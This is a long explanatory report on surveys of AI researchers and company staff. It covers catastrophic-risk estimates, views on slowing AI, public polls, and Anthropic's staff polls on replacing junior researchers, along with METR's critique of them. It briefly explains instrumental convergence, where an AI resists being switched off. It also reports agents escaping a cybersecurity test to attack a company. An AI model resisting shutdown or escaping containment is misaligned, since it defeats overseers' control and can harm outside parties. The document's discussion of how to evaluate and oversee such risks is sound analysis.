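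The same experts gave 18 of the 24 risks a more than 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if business continues as usual. The study set a much lower bar for a catastrophe than ESPAI did, so its results sound far more alarming. Its examples are more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses, and a single severe hurricane can cost that much. If the 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be above 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%. But the risks overlap (an AI-assisted cyberattack is also an example of a dangerous capability), so the experts' overall estimate would probably be lower.

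The University College London survey fits ESPAI's list of concerns better than it fits ESPAI's extinction figures. Karanam, who sorted most of the answers to the open question about researchers' greatest worry, notes that existential risk did not reach the top ten. In Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, the team says it valued the answers as evidence of current perceptions of risk, not as predictions. But the article's subtitle, "Our survey suggests not", goes too far, because more than four in ten researchers in ESPAI thought that a catastrophe caused by AI deserved substantial or extreme concern.

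### Familiarity with safety concepts

Severin Field, who also led the interviews about automating AI research, surveyed experts in 2025 to find out why they disagree so much about catastrophic risk. Of those surveyed, 78% agreed or strongly agreed that "technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks". But only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, one of the basic ideas in AI safety.

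Instrumental convergence is the prediction that advanced AI systems with very different goals will tend to pursue some of the same intermediate goals, such as self-preservation. A system designed to cure a disease and one designed to trade shares would both fail if someone switched them off, so both would have a reason to prevent that from happening.

The least concerned participants were also the least familiar with AI safety concepts such as instrumental convergence. Field suggests that people who want to communicate AI safety should start by explaining these concepts. That makes sense if unfamiliarity causes the lack of concern. But people may also be unfamiliar with the concepts because they find the danger far-fetched and see little reason to read about it, while those who are already worried soon learn the terms. To find out, organisers could explain instrumental convergence to a random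 half of their respondents before asking everyone about risk.

If ESPAI's respondents know as little about these ideas as Field's, many of them estimated the chance of losing control of AI without having heard one of the main arguments for expecting it. Considering that argument could raise or lower their estimates a lot.

### Faster, slower or the same

ESPAI respondents were asked in 2024 which pace of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic. According to Portfolio, 34% chose faster progress, 29% chose the current speed and 34% chose slower progress.

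The share choosing "much slower" rose from 5% in 2023 to 9%. With 700 answers in each round, the margin of error on that difference would be about 2.7 points, so the rise is probably not due to chance. The group is still much smaller than the 25% who chose a milder slowdown.

The London team asked instead about developing AI as quickly as possible, which four in ten respondents opposed and 29% supported (Tech Brew, 2025). Some of those opposed may be happy with the current pace rather than want a slowdown. In the same survey, 51% thought AI research would inevitably lead to AGI and 24% disagreed, but the question included no timeframe.

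ESPAI's respondents agreed much more about safety research, with 72% wanting more or much more of it. Since 63% preferred the current pace of progress or a faster one, at least about a third (72% + 63% − 100% = 35%) wanted more safety research without wanting slower progress, assuming that the people who answered the two questions were similar.

### Why high risk need not mean slowing down

Many researchers see a high risk and still don't want to slow down. In 2024, 51% gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or something comparable, but only 34% wanted slower progress. Even if all of the 34% were among the 51%, a third of the researchers who saw that much risk did not want slower progress.

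This can be perfectly consistent, because the case for slowing down depends on how much it would reduce the risk. Let *p* be the probability of catastrophe at the current pace, *q* the probability at a slower pace, *L* the harm a catastrophe would do, and *C* the cost of delay, such as medical treatments that arrive later. Slowing down is worthwhile if

(*p* − *q*) × *L* > *C*.

Suppose the delay would do 1% as much harm as a catastrophe. A researcher who thinks the risk is 20% at either speed, perhaps because only a technical discovery could reduce it, should oppose slowing down. A colleague who puts the risk at 4% now and 2% at a slower pace should favour it, even though her estimate of the current risk is only a fifth of the first researcher's.

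People also differ in how much risk they will accept. The Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, ran a survey about AI and national security. *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, its report on the survey, says that 61% of respondents put the chance of an AI-induced catastrophe at or above the threshold they would set for continuing to pursue US leadership in AI. Apparently, they thought the risk had already reached the most they would accept for the sake of that lead. These respondents were not AI researchers, but two researchers can also agree that the risk is 10% and disagree about whether that is tolerable.

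Another reason to oppose a slowdown is the fear that less careful competitors would catch up. ESPAI's instructions rule out this reason, but it could affect answers to other polls.

### The Cybernews poll

ESPAI's latest answers predate the 2026 events that made AI risk front-page news. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and attacked the company Hugging Face. In September, according to SMARTmania, the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic with a public warning, and the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development.

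Between 1 and 9 October 2026, the news site Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers online. All had published or contributed to papers on AI or machine learning, including preprints. According to Playtech, 43.7% were from Europe, 26.2% from Asia and 21.4% from North America. Press reports don't state how Cybernews recruited them or how many people it approached, so readers can't calculate a response rate.

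When Cybernews asked about the pace of frontier AI development, 39.2% chose slowing it and another 15.7% chose a temporary pause, for a total of 54.9%. This is the poll's best-known result, and it has appeared in two forms, both correct. Playtech's headline says that almost 40% want to slow the development of advanced AI, while Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, writes that more than half favour slowing or stopping it, though "stopping" here means only a temporary pause. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* gives both versions.

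A further 25.5% wanted to keep the current pace. The remaining 19.6% must have given some other answer, perhaps that they wanted a faster pace or had no opinion.

With so few people, even a random sample would have a margin of error of about 10 points, so the true share for slowing or pausing could be anywhere from 45% to 65%. Recruitment may have skewed the result more. If people who wanted a slowdown were about 2.4 times as likely to take part as everyone else, the poll would find 55% even with the true share still at 34%, as in ESPAI. A difference that large is possible in a small poll held during a public argument about slowing down. Opinion may well have shifted since 2024, but this poll can't show by how much.

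The estimates of risk don't suggest a large increase in alarm. Alliancy reports that over four in ten gave at least a 10% chance to an AI catastrophe this century, which is no higher than the 51% in ESPAI who gave that chance to extinction or permanent disempowerment. "Catastrophe" also sounds broader, which should have raised the answers. Meanwhile, 48.5% expected AI's long-term effect on humanity to be fairly or very good, 19.4% somewhat negative and 9.7% extremely negative.

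In the Cybernews survey, 37.9% of respondents chose misuse by people, such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and disinformation, as the biggest risk of the next ten years. Another 28.2% chose structural effects, which include concentrated power, economic disruption and weaker institutions, and 20.4% chose misalignment, where AI systems pursue goals their designers didn't intend. The share choosing misalignment is far higher than the few per cent who raised existential risk or human control in the London survey, but Cybernews respondents chose from a short list.

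Cybernews also asked about recursive self-improvement, the feedback process that could lead to an intelligence explosion. Of the respondents, 26.2% thought this was already possible, 21.4% expected it within two years, 35% expected it in three to 25 years, and 2.9% said it would never happen. When asked whether a self-improving system could pose a major risk to humanity within five years, 30.4% found it very plausible, 33.3% somewhat plausible, and 7.8% not at all plausible.

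Alliancy opens by saying that nearly two thirds of the researchers find a major risk within five years plausible. That statement omits the condition that the system can improve itself. "Plausible" is also vague, since one researcher might use it for a 5% chance and another for a 50% chance.

While 22.3% of respondents thought AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years, 19.4% expected it in three to five years, and 3.9% considered it impossible. Yet 52.4% said that reaching AGI requires a fundamental breakthrough. Only 19.4% thought current methods were enough, and 26.2% thought they might be. Adding up the shares shows that at least 18% of respondents said both that AGI exists or will arrive within five years and that it requires a breakthrough. Some of them may expect the breakthrough soon, but others may not have thought much about how their answers fit together.

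They were more cautious about superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses the best human experts in many fields. According to Alliancy, 69.6% thought achieving it would require a breakthrough. Playtech reports that 5.9% thought it already existed, 20.6% expected it in six to ten years and 12.7% thought it could take more than 25 years.

### How the public compares

In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, 56% of AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years, compared with 17% of US adults, according to Portfolio. The experts' optimism is consistent with their high estimates of extinction risk, because someone can expect a good outcome and still see a 10% chance of disaster.

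The public is also keener than researchers to slow AI down, although no poll has asked both groups the same question about pace. In a September 2026 poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, 64% of US adults said AI was developing too fast, 27% at about the right pace and 8% too slowly. The Los Angeles Times article *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* reports that about three quarters of Democrats chose "too fast", compared with about half of Republicans, and that people under 30 were more concerned than people over 60. About eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

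Only 8% of the public said AI was developing too slowly, while 34% of ESPAI's respondents wanted faster progress. But ESPAI's respondents answered nearly two years before the public did, and before the incidents of 2026. The researchers in the Cybernews survey answered at about the same time as the public, and at most 19.6% of them could have wanted development to speed up. The gap between researchers and the public may therefore have narrowed, but the Cybernews sample is too weak to establish this.

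In other countries, about half the public wants a pause. The polling company Public First surveyed more than 2,000 people in each of six countries for Politico from 13 to 15 September 2026. Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* reports that 45.1% to 50.8% supported a pause, while 30.6% to 39.8% wanted work on more powerful systems to continue. Dima's *Cursa pentru AI începe să sperie. Se cere o pauză* (2026) reports that support for a pause was highest in the United Kingdom. She adds that many people in several countries would let their own country fall behind in AI if that made development safer.

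Only 15.7% of the Cybernews researchers chose a pause, but they could also choose to slow down. Public First asked respondents whether to pause, because AI is already advanced enough, or continue, for the sake of large benefits. Anyone who wanted a moderate slowdown had to choose one of these or neither. The pause option also combined two opinions, since a person might want a pause for safety without thinking that AI is already advanced enough.

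Many members of the public also see a risk of extinction. In each of the six countries, between 55% and 65% saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, and on average 12% thought it almost certain. These answers are hard to compare with ESPAI's percentages because "moderate" is as vague as "plausible".

Portfolio reports that members of the public in LEAP expected less progress than the experts in 71% of the forecasts. For example, the experts predicted that generative AI would assist with 18% of US working hours by 2030, while the public's median estimate was 10%. The public's unease about speed therefore doesn't seem to come from expecting more progress than experts do.

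## What AI companies learn from surveying their own staff

Surveys that recruit from lists of published authors miss many researchers at the leading AI companies, but the companies can reach them with an internal message. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published a broad study of how its engineers work with AI. It also polls groups of fewer than 20 people about individual new models and uses the answers to help judge how dangerous a model is.

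### The August 2025 study

In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers, interviewed 53 of them at length and analysed 200,000 transcripts from Claude Code, a tool that lets Claude write, edit and run code. The company's strongest models at the time were Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4.

Just over half of the respondents (68) volunteered after the researchers posted the survey in several of the company's Slack channels. The researchers also chose 20 varied teams from the organisation chart and messaged five to ten people in each. Of these 207 people, 64 (31%) responded. The interviewees were the first 53 people to respond.

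Anthropic warns that people with strong views about Claude, good or bad, may have been more likely to take part. The answers weren't anonymous, so employees may have described their employer's product more favorably than they otherwise would have. Comparing the volunteers with those contacted by direct message would have been an easy way to check for self-selection, but Anthropic reports only combined results.

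Respondents estimated how much of their daily work involved Claude and how much it raised their productivity, both at the time of the survey and a year earlier. The average share of work rose from 28% to 59%, which Anthropic rounds to 60% in its summary. The average productivity gain rose from 20% to 50%. Fourteen percent of respondents reported that Claude more than doubled their productivity.

Anthropic correctly says that both measures more than doubled in a year, but the improvement in Claude's help raised output by only about a quarter, from 1.2 times what staff would produce without Claude (a 20% gain) to 1.5 times (a 50% gain). The earlier figures are also recollections, and Anthropic acknowledges that memory can distort them.

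Anthropic sees some support for the 50% figure in its own records. When it introduced Claude Code across its engineering teams, merged pull requests (code changes that the team accepts) per engineer per day rose by 67%. This measure counts changes regardless of size, though, and engineers with an AI tool may make more small ones. The company also cites an experiment by METR in which experienced developers overestimated how much AI had helped them.

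### What the extra output consists of

Employees estimated that 27% of the work they did with Claude wouldn't have been done without it. They mentioned data dashboards, documentation, additional tests and experiments that would have taken too long by hand. One researcher described running many copies of Claude at once, each trying a different approach to the same problem.

The reported 50% gain in output includes new work that nobody would have done without Claude. If Claude has a part in 59% of all work, and 27% of that is new, then about 16% of all work is new. Suppose an engineer would have produced 100 units of work without Claude and now produces 150. About 24 of those units are new work, which leaves 126 units of the kind of work that was worth doing before. By this rough estimate, nearly half of the gain comes from new work. Some of it may turn out to be very valuable, especially in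 research, but 50% more output may not be worth 50% more to the company.

Respondents also estimated Claude's effect on each kind of task. On average, they reported spending a little less time and producing considerably more in almost all categories. But some people spent much more time on tasks when they used Claude, because they had to clean up its code or work out what the code did. Others chose to spend longer, for instance on testing that they would previously have skipped.

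More than half of the respondents said they could "fully delegate" only 0 to 20% of their work. Some took this to mean work that needed no checking, while others accepted a light check. In the interviews, people described handing over tasks that were boring, self-contained or easy to verify. They kept high-level design and decisions that depended on "taste", so even an engineer who uses Claude all day can be far from replaceable.

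The transcripts don't depend on anyone's memory. Anthropic compared transcripts from February and August 2025 and rated each task's difficulty from 1 (a basic edit) to 5 (weeks or months of expert work).

| Measure | February 2025 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Average difficulty of the task | 3.2 | 3.8 |
| Longest run of actions without human input, on average | 9.8 | 21.2 |
| Human messages per transcript | 6.2 | 4.1 |
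| Share of transcripts that involve new features | 14.3% | 36.9% |
| Share that involve design or planning | 1.0% | 9.9% |

These figures support the claim that staff were giving Claude longer and harder tasks, but they don't show how much faster the work went. Because Anthropic sampled transcripts in proportion, the shares also don't show whether the total amount of any kind of work increased. A team that moved its feature work into Claude Code would raise the share of feature work without building more features.

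Some interviewees feared losing the coding skills they need to check Claude's work, a problem Anthropic calls the "paradox of supervision". Losing these skills could also make later staff surveys less reliable, since engineers who no longer write code by hand will find it harder to judge how long a task would have taken them without Claude.

### Polls about replacing a junior colleague

For its system cards, Anthropic asks a small group of staff how close a model comes to doing a junior researcher's whole job. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* has a section on an "internal model evaluation and use survey", and the practice became more important with the next models. The table below draws on the system cards for Claude Opus 4.5 (2025) and Claude Opus 4.6 (2026), and on Anthropic's poll for Claude Mythos Preview. It gives uplift as a multiple, so a 100% gain appears as 2×.

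| Model | Respondents | Question | Answers | Reported uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 18, mostly from the 30 heaviest users of Claude Code | Can it completely automate a junior machine-learning researcher? | None said yes; two called it a near-complete replacement, with caveats | Median 2×, mean 3.2× |
| Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 16, including people in general research and infrastructure | Is it more likely than not that three months of better scaffolding and tooling would make it a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher? | At first 11 said unlikely, three likely and two already possible; after follow-up, Anthropic counted no one as saying yes | Median 2×, mean 2.5× |
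| Mythos Preview (2026) | 18 | Is it already a drop-in replacement for an entry-level research scientist or engineer? | One said yes | Geometric mean about 4× |

Scaffolding is the software around a model that lets it use tools, keep track of a long task and correct itself. Respondents to the Opus 4.6 question were therefore partly forecasting what colleagues could build around the model in three months. In the Opus 4.5 poll, most respondents said they would rather lose the new model than Claude Code, so much of the benefit evidently came from the surrounding software. This dependence on software makes a model's limits hard to judge from a few weeks of use.

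Anthropic also changed its rule for interpreting the answers. For Opus 4.5, it said in the card that it would rule out the dangerous capability if fewer than half of the participants thought the model could completely automate a junior researcher and the median uplift was below 3×. This standard was lenient, since eight of the 18 participants could have said yes without breaching it. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic set no number in advance. It said only that if a model had the capability, it would expect many yes answers across most or all kinds of work in the company.

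Anthropic also changed whom it surveyed. The Opus 4.5 participants had each spent more than two hours deliberately testing the model on their own research tasks and taking notes. For the Opus 4.6 poll, Anthropic included a wider range of staff, because the people who use Claude the most may have work that is unusually easy to automate. But it recognised that people who use a model less know less about what it can do.

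Because of this change, the uplift figures don't form a trend. The mean fell from 3.2× to 2.5× even though Opus 4.6 did better than Opus 4.5 in almost all of Anthropic's tests. Anthropic attributes the lower estimates to the smaller share of heavy users. The direct comparison of models is more useful because each person judged both. None of the 16 respondents thought the improvement from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 was bigger than the previous one.

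The means also don't show how much respondents differed. In the Opus 4.5 poll, nine of the 18 reported gains of less than 100%. The mean gain was 220%, so the other nine must have averaged more than 340%, or over 4.4×. In the Opus 4.6 poll, estimates from colleagues using the same model ran from 1.3× to 8×, a sixfold range.

The average for Mythos Preview was a geometric mean, which is never higher than the ordinary mean of the same numbers. For example, if three people report 2×, 4× and 8×, the geometric mean is 4× (the cube root of their product) and the ordinary mean is about 4.7×. The ordinary mean for Mythos Preview must therefore have been at least about 4×, which is higher than in both earlier polls. This suggests a real rise in what staff reported, although different people may have answered each poll.

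The answers on replacement don't show the same rise. Two of 16 people initially said Opus 4.6 could already replace an entry-level colleague, while only one of 18 thought this of Mythos Preview, a stronger model. With so few people, one unusual respondent or misread question can reverse the apparent trend.

Staff comments on the models' weaknesses may be more useful than counts of yes and no answers, because the company can use the comments to decide what to test next, which it can't do with the counts. Staff said that Opus 4.5 did well on clearly specified tasks but didn't grasp the wider goal as a human employee would. Several thought that Opus 4.6 had enough "raw power" for entry-level work and that, with some guidance, it sometimes finished a week-long task in less than a day. But it missed side effects that the tests didn't cover, had trouble revising a plan when new information arrived,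 and lost track of large codebases.

For some later models, Anthropic has argued by comparison with a stronger model. If the stronger model lacks a dangerous capability, the weaker one should lack it too. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 concludes that the model doesn't go beyond the capabilities of Mythos Preview, and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 says that the model is not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5. This argument is only as good as the evidence about the stronger model, which for Mythos Preview included the poll of 18 people.

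### How a poll enters a safety decision

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy lists capabilities that require the company to take extra precautions. One of them, AI R&D-4, is the ability to do the whole job of a junior Anthropic researcher who works remotely. The company worries that AI that can do research by itself could speed up progress too much for the company's methods of assessing and reducing risk to keep up.

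Anthropic's testing teams write a report on each new model, and a separate team criticises it. The Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive then decide whether the model has crossed the threshold. Anthropic says the staff poll for Opus 4.6 was meant to inform the officer's decision.

The company used to rely on automated tests to rule the capability out. It reasoned that a model that can't do short research tasks certainly can't do a researcher's whole job. This works only while models fail the tests, because a model that passes may still be unable to do the job, which also involves weeks of work on vague problems, cooperation with colleagues and a sense of what the organisation needs.

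On a set of scaled-down research projects, a score below 0.6 would have ruled out AI R&D-4. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.5 scored 0.604 and Opus 4.6 scored 0.612. In another test, Opus 4.6 used an experimental scaffold to make low-level code run 427 times faster. Anthropic had estimated that a 300-fold speed-up would take an expert about 40 hours. Opus 4.6 still fell short on a few tests, such as writing a compiler for an unfamiliar programming language, but Anthropic decided that most of the tests no longer gave useful evidence.

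Anthropic therefore relied more on the judgement of its staff. In the Opus 4.5 card, it described the staff poll as one of several things that informed its decision, but in the Opus 4.6 card it wrote that its determination "rests primarily" on the poll. It also looked at how employees used Claude Code and found many real research tasks that the model failed but an entry-level researcher would have found straightforward. Still, Anthropic called its case weaker than for any previous model and expected that near-future models could well cross the threshold.

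Anthropic had partly protected itself in case the 16 respondents were wrong, because it already had the main extra safeguard required for a model that crosses AI R&D-4. That safeguard is a written case that the model won't cause serious harm by pursuing goals of its own. The threshold also requires a level of security that Anthropic already had in place. When it released Opus 4.5, Anthropic promised to write such a report for every more capable frontier model, whether or not the model had crossed the threshold, and it did so for Opus 4.6.

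In November 2025 Anthropic said that, because of this promise, it didn't expect its evaluations for the threshold to be "load-bearing" in future. Yet in its February 2026 Risk Report it used the Opus 4.6 poll as the main support for a broader claim, that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research in any field.

### METR's objections

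METR, an outside reviewer, assessed that argument in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the risk was very low but thought the evidence in the Risk Report was inadequate to show it. Anthropic gave METR the questionnaire and other unpublished material, so METR could criticise details that aren't in the system card.

METR called an objection "significant" if it created real uncertainty about a claim without overturning the main conclusion, and "minor" if it was very unlikely to affect that conclusion.

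| Objection | METR's rating |
|---|---|
| The lowest answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50% | Significant |
| Staff may be poor judges of how AI affects their work | Significant |
| AI could speed up research dramatically before it can do all of it | Significant |
| Anthropic didn't show that AI research would be the first dangerous field for AI to automate | Significant |
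| The title and wording of the survey could encourage a "no" | Minor |
| Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied a higher risk | Minor |
| Only 16 people answered | Minor |

The answer options are probably the most damaging problem. Someone who saw a 1% chance that Opus 4.6 could soon replace an entry-level researcher had to tick the same box as someone who saw a 49% chance. If all 16 respondents had thought the chance was 40%, Anthropic would have reported that nobody thought the model met the threshold, even though a 40% chance is far from a very low risk. METR suggested adding an option for chances below 1%, or letting people enter any percentage.

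The objection about partial automation is that asking staff whether the model could replace a researcher, as Anthropic did, would not reveal the danger until very late. If AI did all the programming, ran every experiment and analysed the results, while people only decided what to investigate, staff could truthfully answer no even though AI progress might be accelerating enormously. Asking about uplift comes closer to detecting this, but METR's own experiments on developers' productivity made it doubt that staff can estimate uplift well.

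METR also found that Anthropic told employees the survey's purpose, introducing it as "one of our main inputs on ruling out or in ASL-4", the safety level associated with the threshold. The key question appeared in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months. An unsure employee could easily take this as a hint. METR saw nothing wrong with stating the purpose but recommended more neutral wording.

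The follow-up conversations are harder to judge. Anthropic contacted all five people who had said that replacement was likely or already possible. It had some reason to do so, because several had given other answers that seemed to conflict with this one, such as a very low estimate of their own uplift. According to the system card, all five either had an easier or different threshold in mind or became more pessimistic on reflection.

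But nobody contacted the 11 people who answered "unlikely" to check whether they had also misread the question. Correcting mistakes only among the other answers will bias the result toward "unlikely", even if every conversation is fair. People may also be more reluctant to tell a colleague in a direct message that a model is dangerous than to tick a box saying so. METR saw no sign of strong pressure, though it had only summaries of the conversations.

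### Anthropic's response

While METR was preparing its review, Anthropic told it that one of the five had never directly answered the question again, explaining that this person "was clearly answering something different". METR considered the Risk Report's statement that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold inaccurate. A better summary would be that 15 people put the chance below 50% after the follow-up and one didn't give a direct answer.

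METR rated this a significant problem in its original review but left it out of the updated version because it expected Anthropic to correct the Risk Report. It also expected Anthropic to add that the survey had asked about "modest" improvements in scaffolding. Without that word, readers could think staff had ruled out more than they had.

The review warrants some caution because Anthropic had the right to veto its publication, an arrangement METR wants to end. Anthropic made no redactions, however, and the published criticism is fairly blunt. METR says it would probably have disagreed with the Risk Report's conclusion if it had relied only on the evidence in that report.

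Its agreement is based largely on other evidence, mainly its own tests of the model and the fact that months of public use had produced no credible report of Opus 4.6 automating a dangerous field of research. This is reassuring about Opus 4.6, but evidence from public use isn't available when a company is deciding whether to release a model, which is when Anthropic needs the staff poll most.

### What 16 answers can show

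Suppose that every respondent had clearly said no, and that Anthropic had chosen all 16 at random from a large technical staff. Let *p* be the share of the whole staff who would say yes. The chance that 16 random people all say no is

(1 − *p*)¹⁶.

To find the largest share that is still reasonably compatible with this result, set the chance to 5% and solve for *p*:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/16) ≈ 0.17.

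So at 95% confidence, up to about 17% of the staff could believe that the model meets the threshold. Larger polls would narrow this down:

| Respondents, all saying no | Share of the whole staff who could still say yes |
|---|---|
| 16 | 17% |
| 18 | 15% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 132 (the number in the August 2025 study) | 2.2% |
| 299 | 1% |

If the person who never gave a direct answer in the real poll is counted as a yes, the upper limit on the share of staff who would say yes rises from 17% to about 26%. Before any follow-up, five of the 16 first answers (31%) were yes. The 95% confidence interval for that share runs from 11% to 59%, so a majority of the staff might have said yes. For Mythos Preview, one yes out of 18 is compatible with a share of up to about 24%.

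These calculations make the polls look more reliable than they are, because Anthropic didn't choose respondents at random. It took people from particular channels and roles, and there is no formula for how far their views differ from everyone else's.

Anthropic asked people about entry-level work in their own domain, so a minority could answer yes and be right without the majority being wrong. For example, the model might be able to replace a beginner who optimises code but not one who designs experiments. If 17% of the staff worked in areas like code optimisation, a poll of 16 could miss all of them, and the company would learn nothing about the work that AI was closest to taking over.

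Still, METR was reasonable to rate the sample size as a minor problem. Even if 1,600 people had all ticked "below 50%", leaving almost no sampling error, Anthropic couldn't have told whether they meant 1% or 49%. It would have learned more by asking the same 16 people a better question than by asking 1,600 people the old one.

### A survey that companies could repeat

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 measures of how far AI has automated AI research and of the effects. One is a regular survey of how researchers use AI and how much it helps with each kind of task, such as coding, designing experiments, analysing data and checking AI's output. The proposed questions include how many hours a week AI saves, how far it could replace a newly hired junior researcher, and how much it will speed up AI progress over the next six months.

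Asking "to what extent" AI could replace a junior researcher allows for degrees, unlike Anthropic's questions about complete automation. Asking task by task could also reveal partial automation, a possibility METR thought Anthropic had neglected. But the wording needs some work. The suggested question "What percentage speed-up do you experience when using AI tools for this task?" assumes a speed-up, although some of Anthropic's engineers said that certain tasks took them longer with Claude.

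Companies could also compare answers between teams. If AI helps capabilities teams much more than safety teams, safety work may fall behind. Company-wide results would not show this difference, and 16 or 18 respondents are too few to divide into teams.

Chan and colleagues consider such a survey easy to run and not very sensitive commercially, but they list several weaknesses. Staff may overrate a tool because it is new, then underrate it once they have grown used to it and expect more. An engineer who compares today's model with working alone might report 3×, while a colleague who compares it with last year's model reports 1.2×. Companies could reduce this problem by stating the comparison in the question and keeping it the same every time.

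Staff surveys can miss the gains from complete automation. If AI takes over a task entirely, researchers may stop thinking of it as part of their job and no longer report any gain from it. The surveys may also leave out new tasks, such as reading long logs of what AI agents have done.

As their main safeguard, Chan and colleagues propose never relying on a single measure. A company could check the survey against software that records how researchers spend their time, and against experiments that compare people working with and without AI. If staff report large gains but still spend their days on the same tasks, someone should find out why. They also suggest that outside organisations design the surveys, which would make it harder for a company to word the questions in its own favour.

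Chan and colleagues also propose a survey about AI's part in major decisions, such as launching a training run or releasing a model. Staff would answer it each time their company made such a decision. The likely bias here is in the opposite direction, since researchers may not want to admit how much they left to AI. The answers would also reveal a lot about a company's strategy, so Chan and colleagues suggest that companies might report them confidentially to governments.

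They cite Anthropic's poll on Opus 4.5 as evidence that the productivity survey is practical, but give no equivalent from OpenAI or Google DeepMind. For Google, they instead cite the share of the company's new code that AI generates, which is 50%. This measure of output doesn't depend on what employees think of the tool, but it doesn't show how much time the code saved them or whether they could have managed without it.

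## How engineers' estimates of their own speed compare with measurements

Engineers can only guess how long their work would have taken without AI, but researchers can measure this in an experiment. In early 2025, METR ran a trial that asked developers how much AI had helped and also recorded how long they took. The developers thought AI had made them faster, but it had made them slower. METR knows of no other study that collected both kinds of data from the same developers.

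### The 2025 trial

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) studied 16 experienced developers from large open-source projects, who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether the developer could use AI for each task.

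The developers defined the tasks before the coin flip, so using AI couldn't inflate the result by changing what counted as a task. In studies that count lines of code or accepted changes, a developer can look more productive just by writing longer code or splitting one change into two.

The 16 developers completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. When AI was allowed, they could choose any tool or none, and they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. The table shows what the forecasts and the result mean for a task that takes an hour without AI.

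| | Change in time with AI | Time for a one-hour task | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% | 37 minutes | 1.64× |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | −38% | 37 minutes | 1.61× |
| Developers' forecast | −24% | 46 minutes | 1.32× |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% | 48 minutes | 1.25× |
| Measured | +19% | 71 minutes | 0.84× |

The confidence interval for the slowdown ran from 2% to 39%, so the true effect may have been small. But the 20% time saving the developers believed they had made is far outside that range.

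The measured times also came from the developers, who reported how long they had worked on each task. But this only required them to track work they had done, not to imagine doing it another way. The team could check from screen recordings that the developers had kept to the rules.

The slowdown was measured with early-2025 tools in a setting that was hard for them. The developers knew their projects intimately, the code averaged over a million lines, and reviewers held contributions to high standards. Only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before. Becker and colleagues warn that the result doesn't rule out AI being useful in other settings, or later models speeding up the same developers. Developers may still misjudge their own speed with newer tools, but nobody has repeated the comparison of estimated and measured speed with those tools.

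### Why METR could not simply repeat the trial

In August 2025 METR began a second experiment, using newer AI tools, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reports that the returning developers took 18% less time when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference to either group's speed.

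METR considers even these figures unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those who did said they had held back some tasks because they might be randomly assigned to do them without AI. One developer avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours without it.

Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take two hours by hand. AI doesn't help with eight of them but cuts the other two to half an hour each. With AI, all ten take 17 hours instead of 20, a saving of 15%. If the developer submits only the eight where AI doesn't help, the experiment will find no saving.

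Other problems made the results harder to interpret. METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to do tedious work without AI. One developer completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. Developers who used agents, which can work unattended for long stretches, often did something else while they waited and found it hard to say how long a task had taken.

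METR thinks the real speed-up was probably larger than its estimates but calls its data "only very weak evidence" for how much larger. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, an outside reanalysis, filled in the missing tasks and developers with values chosen to favour AI and estimated a speed-up of about 20%. That is well below the doubling or tripling that people often report, although the estimate depends on assumptions about people who never took part.

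### Value and speed

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 people in technical jobs. The largest groups were academics and PhD students (129), software engineers (87), researchers (71) and founders or managers (48). METR separated two kinds of uplift that earlier surveys had tended to mix together. Speed uplift is how much longer the same work would have taken without AI, and value uplift is how much more valuable a person's work has become.

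The two differ when AI changes what people choose to do. Imagine a researcher who spends 36 hours of a 40-hour week on her usual work, with no help from AI, and the other four using AI to build an interactive dashboard for her data. By hand, the dashboard would have taken 120 hours. Without AI, the week's work would have taken 36 + 120 = 156 hours, so her speed uplift is 156 / 40 = 3.9×. (METR uses much the same arithmetic for an academic who builds a small website.)

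But without AI she would never have built the dashboard and would have spent those four hours on her usual work. If the dashboard is worth as much to her project as eight hours of that work, her value uplift is (36 + 8) / 40 = 1.1×. She can truthfully report either 3.9× or 1.1×, depending on the survey.

METR's respondents reported a median speed uplift of 3× from AI. The median uplift in value was lower, between 1.4× and 2× across three differently worded questions. One was about how many months equally valuable work would have taken without AI, and another was about how many copies of the respondent, working without AI, the team would need as a replacement.

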